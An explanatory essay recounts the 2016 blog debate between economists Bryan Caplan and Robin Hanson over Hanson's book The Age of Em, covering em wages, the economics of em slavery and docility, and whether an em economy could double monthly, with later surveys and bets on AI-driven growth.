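# The 2016 Debate Between Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson over The Age of Em

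## What is The Age of Em, and what did Caplan and Hanson argue about?

*The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* is a book by the economist Robin Hanson, which Oxford University Press published on 1 June 2016. In it Hanson forecasts the economy of the "em era", a period in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. He calls such a copy an "em", short for brain emulation. Over the summer of 2016 his colleague Bryan Caplan attacked the book in a series of blog posts. Hanson answered on his own blog, and the two debated in public in October.

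Caplan and Hanson are both economists at George Mason University in Virginia. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Hanson was an early designer of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and he writes the blog Overcoming Bias. Caplan, a libertarian, wrote for the economics blog EconLog until February 2022. The quarrel was friendly, and after the October debate Caplan (2016) called Hanson his best friend. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes an older remark by Caplan, who said that a typical economist's new research leaves him thinking "Eh, maybe", while Hanson's strikes him as impossible and then he thinks about it for years.

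### The scenario

Hanson starts by assuming that within a century or so, engineers will be able to record a person's brain in microscopic detail and run a cell-by-cell model of it on a computer. If the model gives the same outputs as the brain did for the same inputs, it behaves as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits. He also assumes that this happens before anyone writes software of human ability from scratch.

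As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and emulating one would require knowing how each cell and connection behaves as well as how they are wired.

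The first scans destroy the brain they record. *The Future of Slavery*, a post Hanson wrote in the middle of the dispute, describes the first people scanned as volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, followed soon by the most promising young children. After that the economy needs few new scans, because an em is a file that can be copied. Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs by finding one excellent, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. There may be trillions of ems, most of them copies of a small number of exceptional people.

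Ems can also run at different speeds. On enough hardware, an em could experience a century in one calendar week. Running slowly is cheaper, and Alexander uses this to work out a retirement plan. If a year at normal speed costs $100 in computer rental, an em with only $10 saved can run at a thousandth of normal speed for 10 cents a year, and a bond paying 1 per cent on the $10 would cover that forever. Ems can also be copied for work. A hospital could give an em surgeon one good night's sleep, save the rested version, and start each shift from a copy of it, deleting the tired copy afterward. Hanson expects many ems to accept such arrangements, because a deleted copy leaves others who are nearly the same person, and he expects the economy to leave behind those who refuse.

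Biological humans cannot compete for most jobs in this world. But they owned all the assets from which the em economy grew, including land, shares and patents, so as a group they can live as wealthy retirees, far from the em cities. Those who have no assets and receive no charity or state support are likely to starve. Hanson expects the world economy to double every month or so, and the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time. He says very little about what follows.

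### Why wages fall to subsistence

Most of this depends on one argument about wages. Suppose a good tax lawyer earns $200,000 a year because good tax lawyers are scarce, and running an em costs $5,000 a year in hardware, energy and cooling. If someone scans an excellent tax lawyer, the first copy can charge close to $200,000. A second copy is still worth running, and so is a hundredth, because each one brings in far more than the $5,000 it costs.

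But each new copy adds to the supply of tax advice and lowers its price. If clients keep spending the same total amount, the wage falls to $100,000 when there are twice as many tax lawyers, $20,000 when there are ten times as many, and $5,000 when there are forty times as many. Copying then stops because another copy would not earn enough to cover the cost of its computer. If the price of hardware later halves, copying resumes until the wage falls to $2,500. This is a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of staying alive. For an em, that is mainly the cost of computer hardware, energy and cooling.

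The lawyer's talent no longer earns her extra pay. An em janitor needs the same computer and so also costs $5,000, and Hanson concludes that em employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than employers do today. Pay still varies with the cost of training for a job. A human tax lawyer, who has to pay for food and housing, would have to match the $5,000 price.

Hanson notes that this argument assumes that enough ems agree to be copied and that ems do not band together to limit their numbers. Both conditions seem easy to meet. A cartel of em tax lawyers, for example, would fail if even one capable lawyer stayed out, because employers could make unlimited copies of her. A law against copying would be a more serious obstacle.

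Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence wherever population can grow faster than output. In his release-day post, *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan praised the book for putting this model at its centre. He considers Malthus a colossal failure as a guide to biological humans, who have become more numerous and much richer since Malthus wrote. Output has grown faster than population because raising a worker takes about two decades and many parents want few children. Ems can be copied, which removes both restraints, so their population can grow faster than output almost by definition.

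ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* quotes Caplan's summary of an earlier exchange with Hanson: "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Simon is Julian Simon, an economist who held that growing populations tend to make people better off. Caplan took Hanson to be conceding that wages would collapse for both humans and robots, while humans grew rich on the land, capital and robots they owned. ThinkProgress replied that the slogan should be Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which is Karl Marx's forecast. That version fits the wage argument better, because a human tax lawyer with no savings would depend on collapsing wages, just as her copies would.

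Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting under Caplan's post of 7 June, asked what the ems were producing and why. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

### What Hanson was trying to do

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson says he set out to take one technology as given and work out its social consequences by applying simple, widely accepted theories from many academic fields. He wanted critics to set aside how probable the technology is and judge how many forecasts he made and how accurately they followed from those theories. He did not ask them to find this future attractive. In the book, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 per cent without that condition.

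Hanson also tried to forecast what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He reasons that people can hardly choose which way to push the future until they know where it is going without a push. This rule explains much of the book's tone, since it leads him to describe, without objecting, outcomes that many readers would find terrible. It also excludes some of the most likely ways for the wage argument to fail, such as a legal cap on copies.

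Caplan liked the book's ambition. He called it "hard social science fiction", a phrase he thought came from the economist Alex Tabarrok, because Hanson tried to stay consistent with known social science, as some novelists do with physics. But he thought it was poorly executed because it read like a diary and its claims ranged "from speculative to insane". Caplan thought an em era was astronomically unlikely but was willing to grant the technology for the sake of argument, so the dispute was almost entirely about its consequences.

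### The exchange from June to October

Caplan had seen an early draft, and Hanson recalls in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan's main worry then was how little it dealt with humans. According to Econlib's *Bryan Caplan*, an index of his posts, the public exchange opened with Caplan's praise on 1 June. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* followed on 7 June with ten criticisms. Caplan's *Succinct Assessment* (2016), posted on 10 June, summarized his view in ten short points.

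Hanson replied to all ten of Caplan's criticisms within a week. On 13 June 2016 Caplan posted a rejoinder and three questions about how Hanson valued ems morally, and Hanson's answers appeared on EconLog the next day. Hanson then asked Caplan to rank him against other social scientists for accuracy and scope. On 16 June Caplan ranked him low on accuracy and very high on scope. Hanson protested that most of his forecasts did not depend on the point Caplan was attacking, and on Twitter he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan published the results on 24 June, and Hanson disputed the scoring the same day.

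The argument then narrowed to slavery. Hanson read up on its economics and posted a summary, *The Future of Slavery*, by 3 July, when the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong. Caplan explained his reasoning on 19 July in *Slavery in the Age of Em* (2016). The next day, in *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson admitted he was surprised that a libertarian economist had such a dark view of competition. Later that month he tried to restate Caplan's position in *My Caplan Turing Test*, and Caplan responded on 28 July. On 17 October they debated whether robots will eventually dominate the world and end human wages at the Soho Forum, a debating series in New York.

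### Ten criticisms, and the small ones among them

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson sorted Caplan's criticisms of 7 June into three groups. He thought six were mainly about language, two about how constant human nature is, and two about economics. He said he took the economic ones most seriously.

| No. | Caplan's criticism | Hanson's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes that ems are as human as anyone | Language |
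| 2 | He exaggerates how much people have changed over time | Human nature |
| 3 | "Marginalized" is the wrong word for humans who own almost everything | Language |
| 4 | Income and conservatism hardly correlate | Language |
| 5 | The forecasts sound taboo only because of odd wording | Language |
| 6 | Employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, so analogies with ordinary humans fail | Human nature |
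| 7 | Attempts to calm the reader backfire | Language |
| 8 | Em lives would be far worse than he suggests | Economics |
| 9 | Monthly doubling of the world economy is not credible | Economics |
| 10 | Ems would probably dispossess or kill biological humans | Language |

The grouping is slightly too favorable to Hanson. The tenth criticism is a calculation about risk, and Caplan asked directly in his rejoinder of 13 June 2016 whether it was wrong. The sixth criticism and slavery became the main topics of the debate that summer.

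Caplan's complaint about conservatism does concern language. Hanson had written that subsistence farmers hold values like those of poor, conservative people today, while foragers resemble the rich and liberal. Caplan objected that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones, so income and overall conservatism are nearly unrelated. Hanson answered that he had just explained which kind of conservatism he meant, and had cited studies linking the culture of nations to their wealth. Caplan replied that the word has a usual meaning, and that an author who departs from it should say so. He may be right about the writing, but his own correction agrees with Hanson's claim about social values.

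The seventh criticism concerns a passage in which Hanson acknowledges that subsistence wages may frighten readers, then says it is "worth remembering" that almost all animals, almost all humans until a few centuries ago and a billion people today have lived at subsistence level. Caplan thought a middle-class American parent would feel worse on hearing this about their child's future. Hanson replied that "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry", and that it wasn't his job to make readers like the em era. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of retreating to a modest claim under attack and returning to the bold one afterwards, because he thought Hanson regularly portrayed the em era favourably. None of the book's forecasts depend on this dispute. Hanson's literal point is sound, but a passage that begins by acknowledging readers' fear is bound to read as comfort.

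Hanson also warns in his introduction that historical fiction makes our ancestors seem more modern than they were, and that our descendants will probably differ from us as much as we differ from those ancestors. Caplan, who finds Shakespeare's characters and the Roman historians more believable than modern ones, thought human nature was largely constant. Hanson called this a tiny point that little else in the book depends on, and said the warning was for people who had read less history than Caplan.

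He also thought it seemed to conflict with the sixth criticism, in which Caplan expects ems to be too unlike ordinary people for comparisons between them to hold. But the two claims are compatible. Human nature can stay the same for centuries and still include a wide range of temperaments, and an employer who can copy anyone has no reason to copy the average person. Caplan needed to show that the most productive workers are among the most docile.

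## Would ems be docile slaves, and would their lives be good?

Hanson expects most ems to be poor and to work much of the time, but he thinks their lives could be fairly good. Ems need never go hungry, fall ill, live in filth or do hard physical labour. Automation would leave them jobs that are at least modestly challenging. Because nearly every em would be poor, poverty would carry less shame than it does in a rich country. Ems could have excellent entertainment in their free time, and could retire comfortably and indefinitely once they could no longer compete for work.

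In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why the people who create ems would not threaten them with hunger, exhaustion and pain to make them work harder. Hanson had written in the book that pain was probably a poor motivator in advanced industrial jobs, since employers today almost never use it. Caplan replied that employers don't use pain because their workers would quit. He is right that how employers treat workers who can quit is weak evidence about what would motivate those who can't, but he still had to show that pain works.

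Caplan also expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, by which he meant "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. If so, Hanson's many comparisons of ems with ordinary people would fail, and the em era would look much like a world run by software written from scratch.

### Caplan's argument in five steps

Caplan made these points separately in June, then combined them on 19 July after Hanson complained that Caplan had given him no argument. Caplan claimed that a large majority of ems, though not all, would effectively be slaves with "little human personality".

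1. Most people will not see ems as human, so the law will not protect them. Empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, and people feel only mild empathy even for large mammals.
2. Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they will make both choices out of self-interest.
3. Apart from those barriers, an employer has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that he doesn't know exactly how much each of them can do.
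4. Copying solves this. The owner makes a few dozen copies of an em, gives them life-or-death incentives and sees what they achieve. He then demands the same from every other copy and threatens them with horrible pain.
5. Human control is unlikely to weaken later. Kind treatment becomes more expensive as the em economy grows, and ems selected for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organize a rebellion.

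Caplan had explained the third step in his June rejoinder, *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, by imagining an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile. By definition 90 per cent of the slaves fall below it, so the owner must kill them or lose credibility. A low quota avoids this but lets the ablest slaves coast. Caplan thought such problems explained why past owners often added rewards, such as cash and better treatment, to their punishments. Copies of one em all start with the same ability, so an owner could set a single quota close to their limit.

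Hanson had objected that slave labourers under Stalin and Hitler were not known for high productivity. Caplan agreed but said the camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies. He pointed instead to the Soviet atomic bomb project, whose top scientists could not flee, feared execution if they failed, and reached their goal quickly.

This example only partly supports Caplan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and Soviet spies had given its scientists a detailed description of the American design. Stalin's government also rewarded the leading scientists with money, cars and country houses. The American project took about three years without a design to copy, and its scientists could resign, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in 1944. So frightened people can do excellent complex work, which counts against Hanson's claim that threats of pain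 help only with routine and physical labour. But Caplan's argument requires them to do it better than free people who want to succeed, and the Soviet scientists did not outperform the Americans.

### Knowing what an em can do and seeing what it does

The fourth step has a more general problem. Test copies show an owner how well an em does on the tasks in the test. If the job is to repeat those tasks, he needs to know little else. But in complex work each task is partly new, and nobody knows in advance how hard it will be. Suppose an em programmer spends a week looking for a software fault and does not find it. Her owner knows she is brilliant, but he can't tell whether she slacked or the fault was unusually well hidden. If he tortures her for bad luck, the punishment is as pointless as those in the quota example. Economists treat hidden ability and hidden effort as separate problems, and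 copying mostly solves the problem of hidden ability.

The owner could give ten copies the same fault to work on and punish the slowest. This would help, but it takes ten times the hardware, and ten copies of one person may well slack in the same way. It also would not help with work that is valuable because the em notices a problem the owner had not thought of.

In a comment on Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that ems would also be too fast for human owners to supervise. If an owner checked on his workers once a day, an ordinary em would experience three or four years between checks, which McCluskey compared to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Top em managers, who run faster, might work for millennia between checks. Other ems would therefore have to supervise, and McCluskey expected them to feel empathy for their workers, as human managers do.

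Owners could try to avoid this by scanning harsh people as overseers. Caplan (2016) noted that plantation overseers saw field slaves every day and treated them badly anyway, because owners selected overseers for their lack of sympathy. But a harsh overseer might not be loyal, and an em overseer would go years at a time without a human watching.

### Are the best workers docile?

Hanson thought he and Caplan agreed on how to settle this question. A competitive em economy would favor the people, training and work habits that produce the most per minute of an em's experience, so the best evidence is the most productive people alive today or in history. The ones Hanson knows are not remotely robot-like. Caplan had taken "robot-like" very literally when he checked pages of the book for accuracy. He expected ems to feel disturbed only by disappointing their masters, to form groups only on command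 and never to disagree with each other. Hanson asked him to name any real workers like that.

This version of Caplan's claim is hard to reconcile with the technology. Hanson defines a good em in the *Introduction* as one whose responses to its surroundings are close to those of the original human. A copy of the most obedient person alive would therefore have that person's moods, friendships and dislikes. Caplan's July wording, "little human personality", is easier to defend.

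Hanson accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept more open ranking and domination than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians still understand all these people by comparing them with people today, and he expects this to work for ems too.

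Hanson also looked for docility in personality research and found it grouped with submissiveness, dependence and pliancy under the heading of passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to new experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs today, while neuroticism lowers it.

These are averages, however, and an employer who can copy people needs only one exception. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and is unrelated to docility. The most able of 8 billion people would then be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Among the most docile one in a thousand, a group of 8 million, the most able would be about 5.2 above. The difference is roughly 17 points on an IQ scale. So a docile genius probably exists, but an employer who insists on one gives up a good deal of ability in an economy where copies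 of the best workers fill whole professions.

Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them, and that this is why slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson answered that docility could matter so much only if rebellion were frequent and expensive. In that case slave owners must either put up with rebellions or settle for extremely docile workers, and both put them at a disadvantage against employers of free ems. The 17 points give some idea of how much owners would give up to get docile workers, so Hanson's argument is stronger unless talented people who are also docile turn out to be common.

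Employers would also have less reason to torture docile workaholics, who would serve gladly without it. Matt Cederholm, another reader of Caplan's July post, asked why employers would not just copy people who enjoy servitude. Such ems' lives might be narrow but not painful. The worst lives in Caplan's scenario would be those of the test copies and of ems who are kept for their talent but are not docile enough to work without torture.

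Hanson replies to the second step that, because early scans destroy the brain, either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will. What most people think of ems may then matter less than the terms on which a few talented volunteers agree to be scanned. But those terms protect an em only while someone enforces them. Hanson notes that if the law came to allow slavery, copies of one productive enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. He also expects scanners to turn soon to promising young children, who have little power to bargain.

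### Alexander's version

Scott Alexander feared a similar outcome but expected engineers to cause it by altering ems, for example by removing most of their sexual desire and giving them the equivalent of stimulants, until they thought about nothing except their task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits of mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repurpose them than to remove them. He argued that breaks make workers more productive, and that this gain does not seem to depend much on motivation. Workers whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities. Those who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and attend to office politics, and love and sex help with relationships. He added that Alexander, who writes long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist, is just the kind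 of person an em economy would copy with little alteration.

The point about breaks is good evidence against extreme submission, but the point about office politics isn't, because a worker who is good at politics may win promotion over colleagues without adding to the firm's output. An owner of ems would be glad to be rid of office politics. One reader also pointed out that an em doing the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over an entire industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to find such changes. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era, which may not last long because fast ems could do so much research in a calendar year.

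### What slave owners did

In his review of the economics of slavery, Hanson treats control over a person's actions, income and pain as three separate property rights. Owners have divided them in four main ways:

- **Full control:** the owner directs the slave's actions closely and uses pain or the threat of it. Examples are rowing a galley, mining silver and picking cotton.
- **Mixed control:** the slave decides many details of the work, rarely suffers deliberate pain and keeps some income or status. Owners used this more for domestic slaves, for complex jobs and for slaves who could easily escape or sabotage the work.
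- **Debt:** the slave owes a fixed sum or a share of earnings but mostly chooses the job and where to live. This was common in the cities of the American South.
- **Ransom:** the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often in return for a debt.

Hanson concludes that harsh control suits simple work. Most em jobs would be complex, so he expects full-control slavery to survive only in some niches of the em economy, even if the law allows it. He admits that easier monitoring and harder escape would favor slavery. He also argues that a poor em can run more slowly and stay free, whereas poor people in the past sometimes sold themselves into slavery to avoid starving.

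The economic historian Bradley Hansen found several errors in this review. Robin Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but the share ranged from at least 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. He had also said that white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave babies, but as many as 10 per cent of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. Historians do not regard indentured servitude as slavery. They have also described well-developed credit markets in the South, so a lack of credit probably did not keep owners from converting slavery into debt.

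The correction about population matters most, because Hanson relied on slaves having usually been a minority, and South Carolina shows that slavery can become the main form of labour where the crops suit it. But the strongest support for his forecast about ems is his claim that owners used gentler methods for complex work, and none of the corrections affects that claim.

### Profit and output

Slavery can make owners rich while making a society poorer. Suppose a free worker produces $50,000 a year and earns $40,000, leaving the employer $10,000. As a slave, the same person produces only $35,000 but costs $10,000 to feed and house. The owner keeps $25,000, although output has fallen by $15,000. *Does Enslaving Others Help the Economy or Not?* (2016) compares slave owners to a factory that looks efficient because the harm from its smoke falls on people downwind. The wider burdens of slavery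 included patrols, insurrections and the lost talents of people who could have learned to read or invent.

Caplan thinks modern slaves would earn their owners much more than free workers earn their employers, because a worker's "credible threat to quit has massive distributional effects". This is plausible for biological humans, whose wages are far above the cost of keeping them alive, but much less plausible for ems, whose wages Hanson expects to fall to subsistence. If an em lawyer costs $5,000 a year to run and a free one earns $5,000, an owner would gain almost nothing by enslaving one.

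A reader commenting under Hanson's review made this point with the economist Evsey Domar's model of slavery, in which owners don't need slaves when free workers earn barely more than subsistence. The reader calculated that if ems earned 0.1 per cent above subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 per cent would use up the entire gain. A reader of another post by Hanson understood Caplan to be claiming that docile ems would have the advantage of asking for less pay. That would hardly matter either, because wages would be close to subsistence and every em would have to accept the market wage or stop running.

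There are two exceptions. First, the earliest copies of a talented person would earn far more than they cost, so people would be most tempted to enslave ems at the start, when Hanson expects the law still to forbid it. Second, a free em's wage has to pay for its computer during leisure as well as work, so an owner could save money by cutting leisure. Whether he gained overall would depend on how much ems need their breaks.

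### Sympathy

In late July Hanson tried to state Caplan's view in terms Caplan would accept, an exercise known as an ideological Turing test. He said Caplan believes that sympathy, even between strangers, has a huge influence on how societies work, and he listed nine things that would follow if people lacked it. Caplan accepted the general description and graded the list.

He agreed that courts would often favour different sides, and partly agreed that bosses would know more about who was working well. He thought the main problem was that managers are too squeamish to act on what they already know. He rejected the suggestion that the United States would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow, because there are prudential reasons not to. He added that Americans would not do it even if it were profitable, and that few would consider it. He also denied that most people would now be slaves, because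 that would take many wars ending in the total defeat of large populations.

Caplan and Hanson largely agreed about why skilled slaves got better treatment in the past, but disagreed about whether copying ems would remove that reason. Caplan attributed the better treatment of artisan and city slaves to owners' poor information about their productivity rather than sympathy. Hanson also explained it by incentives.

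Hanson and Caplan disagree much more about the present. Hanson reads the research on law, firms and slavery as showing that efficiency explains most of what happens and that sympathy has a minor effect. If he is right, slavery would remain unattractive for complex work even if nobody cared about ems. Caplan thinks slavery is profitable but held back by moral feeling, and he expects people to have very little of that feeling for ems. He predicted that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters.

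His evidence was *The Twilight Zone*, a television series in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn that a human-looking figure is a machine. A reader called Kenny replied that fiction is extremely weak evidence, and that he had read a story in which a human feels terrible guilt for hurting a household robot built to shriek and bleed. He doubted that people would be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their local government representatives. But enslaved humans could also beg, and for thousands of years their owners kept them enslaved anyway.

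## Can standard economics forecast an em economy?

Besides criticism about the treatment of ems, Hanson took criticism about growth most seriously. In the book, he suggests that the world economy could double every "month, week, day, or even faster", and he uses one month for the rest of his analysis. At that rate, output would grow by a factor of 4,096 in a year. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes 15 to 25 years to double.

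Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate from about 3 per cent to about 6 per cent, which would let the economy double every 12 years. Three days later he wrote that the economy would never double in a single year, whatever happened with AI.

### Where the one-month figure comes from

One of Hanson's two arguments starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half also took three days, the printer could copy itself in a week. If those parts took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. He concludes that existing manufacturing technology could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months.

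Factories don't multiply like this today, partly because each new one needs workers, whom nobody can yet copy. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He thought making workers as fast as employers need them could easily double or quadruple growth. But going from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month is a 180-fold increase. The rest would have to come from factories copying themselves, cheaper computers, and faster innovation as more ems use and improve those computers. These gains are much harder to estimate.

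Hanson's other argument is historical. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, while the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (In his article, Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, which is faster than these figures imply.) He also counts seven to ten doublings in each era so far, and ten doublings at one a month would take less than a year.

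Two jumps are very few to generalize from, and the forecast also depends on how the curve is fitted. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to the same estimates of world output over two million years. The simpler model adds up separate growth processes. Because industry took over gradually, this model splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller jumps, and it puts the doubling time after the next jump at anywhere from 18 days to four years. The other model lets the old and new economies support each other during a slow transition, and its estimate is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson prefers the second model, but its average error is only slightly lower (1.7 per cent against 1.8), so the data barely distinguish a doubling time of two weeks from one of four years.

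The data are also poor. According to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, most figures for growth before modern times are extremely unreliable, and the modern speed-up may have been a one-off. The economist Michael Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book, and Hanson's series for the farming era relies on the same population estimates as Kremer's. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that the data on foragers and early farmers are weak, but he still expects the economy to start doubling every month or faster within a century or so. The historical argument is a good reason not to rule out another large jump, but it gives little reason to expect a doubling time of a month rather than a year.

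### Bottlenecks

Caplan thought the printer argument had "superficial appeal" but ignored hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and location. He added that if ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He expected Hanson to answer that the em economy would start in whichever country regulated it least. But Caplan wrote that even the least regulated countries have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power.

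A bottleneck can cancel most of the gain from faster work. Suppose a data centre needs ten months for permits and then two months for construction. If ems cut construction to a day, the whole project only shrinks from twelve months to just over ten.

Hanson replied that people could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He also thought a city or nation might remove the obstacles because it could then quickly dominate the world. The arithmetic supports him, since a city that began with a thousandth of world output and doubled it every month would match the rest of the world in ten months. Only one government would need to allow this, although the city would also need enough land, energy and metal.

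Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. People now have about 20 years per doubling to open mines, extend power grids and change laws, while an em economy would have a month. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that month as 83 years, so ems would have plenty of time to plan. But concrete setting and human court cases would take as long as they do now.

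In a comment on Econlib, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, asked Caplan which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, however far technology advanced. He thought Caplan must be assuming that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, is impossible. This is a good reply to Caplan's claim that the economy will *never* double in a year, because that claim has to hold even if technology advances far beyond today's.

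The argument from physics is a weaker defence of Hanson, because governments can still forbid what physics allows. Hanson himself wrote in 2008 that even radical nanotechnology would only make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of the American economy. Physics also limits how long monthly doubling could last. One of Hanson's readers calculated that if industry started with the current tonnage of cement and doubled every month, it could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years.

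### One in a million

Caplan could believe in a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century. But he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they came, would make the economy double every month. Because almost all fantastic claims are false, he gave this one a very low probability before looking at the specific evidence for it, and he thought Hanson's two arguments were too flimsy to raise that probability much.

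Hanson thought this prior was only intuition, and suspected that Caplan would have given equally low odds to manned flight in 1850 or space flight in 1900. Caplan pointed out that people were already flying in 1850, in balloons. He also thought predicting an invention was much easier than predicting that it would quickly transform society.

A low prior is reasonable, but one in a million is hard to defend. These odds already assume that ems exist, which is the strangest part of the forecast. The record of ordinary inventions is weak evidence about one that lets employers copy workers. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risks of AI, Tom Davidson concluded that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule out another acceleration. However, he was considering growth of about 30 per cent a year, which would double an economy about every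 two and a half years.

Caplan and Hanson were also estimating slightly different things. Hanson said his book was mainly about what happens once people have overcome regulatory and other obstacles, while Caplan's odds include the chance that they never do.

### What economists expect from AI

Caplan predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him. He said he would be surprised if Hanson could find even one with no earlier ties to futurism or science fiction who thought monthly doubling plausible. More recent surveys and papers cover AI in general rather than ems, but they give some idea of whether he was right.

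*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, including 43 who work on growth and technological change. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. When the economists were asked to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast rose to only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. Together they gave about a 5 per cent chance of growth above 10 per cent a year in that scenario.

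Caplan was probably right about his profession, because economists who consider 10 per cent growth this unlikely would hardly expect 4,096-fold growth. But they are less certain than he is, since their range includes 7 per cent growth and he would be amazed by 6 per cent.

Their reasons are similar to his. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some economists note that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others point out that power plants and data centres take years to build, or that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

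Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a more formal version of the bottleneck argument by the growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They treat production as a chain whose weakest links hold back the rest, and their results suggest that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones expects AI to keep improving rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

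Some researchers do take much faster growth seriously. Karger and colleagues describe theoretical models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2024 gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. By "explosive" they mean far above recent rates, a much weaker claim than monthly doubling.

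As of early 2026, the American economy had grown by about 2.4 per cent a year since 2021, and Karger and colleagues concluded that any overall effect of AI on the economy was hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. AI may already have affected some groups of workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Danish data show a similar fall unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI.

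Ems might do more for growth than the AI that these economists have in mind. Ems could do every mental task that biological humans can, so the weak links would be land, materials, construction and law. The survey is therefore weaker evidence against Hanson than it first appears, but it still doesn't support a doubling time of a month.

### Betting on growth

People on both sides of this disagreement have bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against such a rise, and the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on it. Alex Tabarrok, a George Mason economist like Caplan and Hanson, sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). An economy growing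 at 15 per cent a year takes about five years to double, so MacAskill could win with growth far below Hanson's forecast.

Caplan has made several such bets. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterms, he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett in *AI Bet!* about how well an AI would do on his exams by January 2029. He argued that at least 95 per cent of new technologies deliver far less than promised. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, a 2023 post on his current blog, Bet On It, he admitted that Barnett would probably win that bet. He then bet Barnett $2,000 against $500 that world output would not grow by 30 per cent in any year before 2043, with both stakes rising or falling with the stock market.

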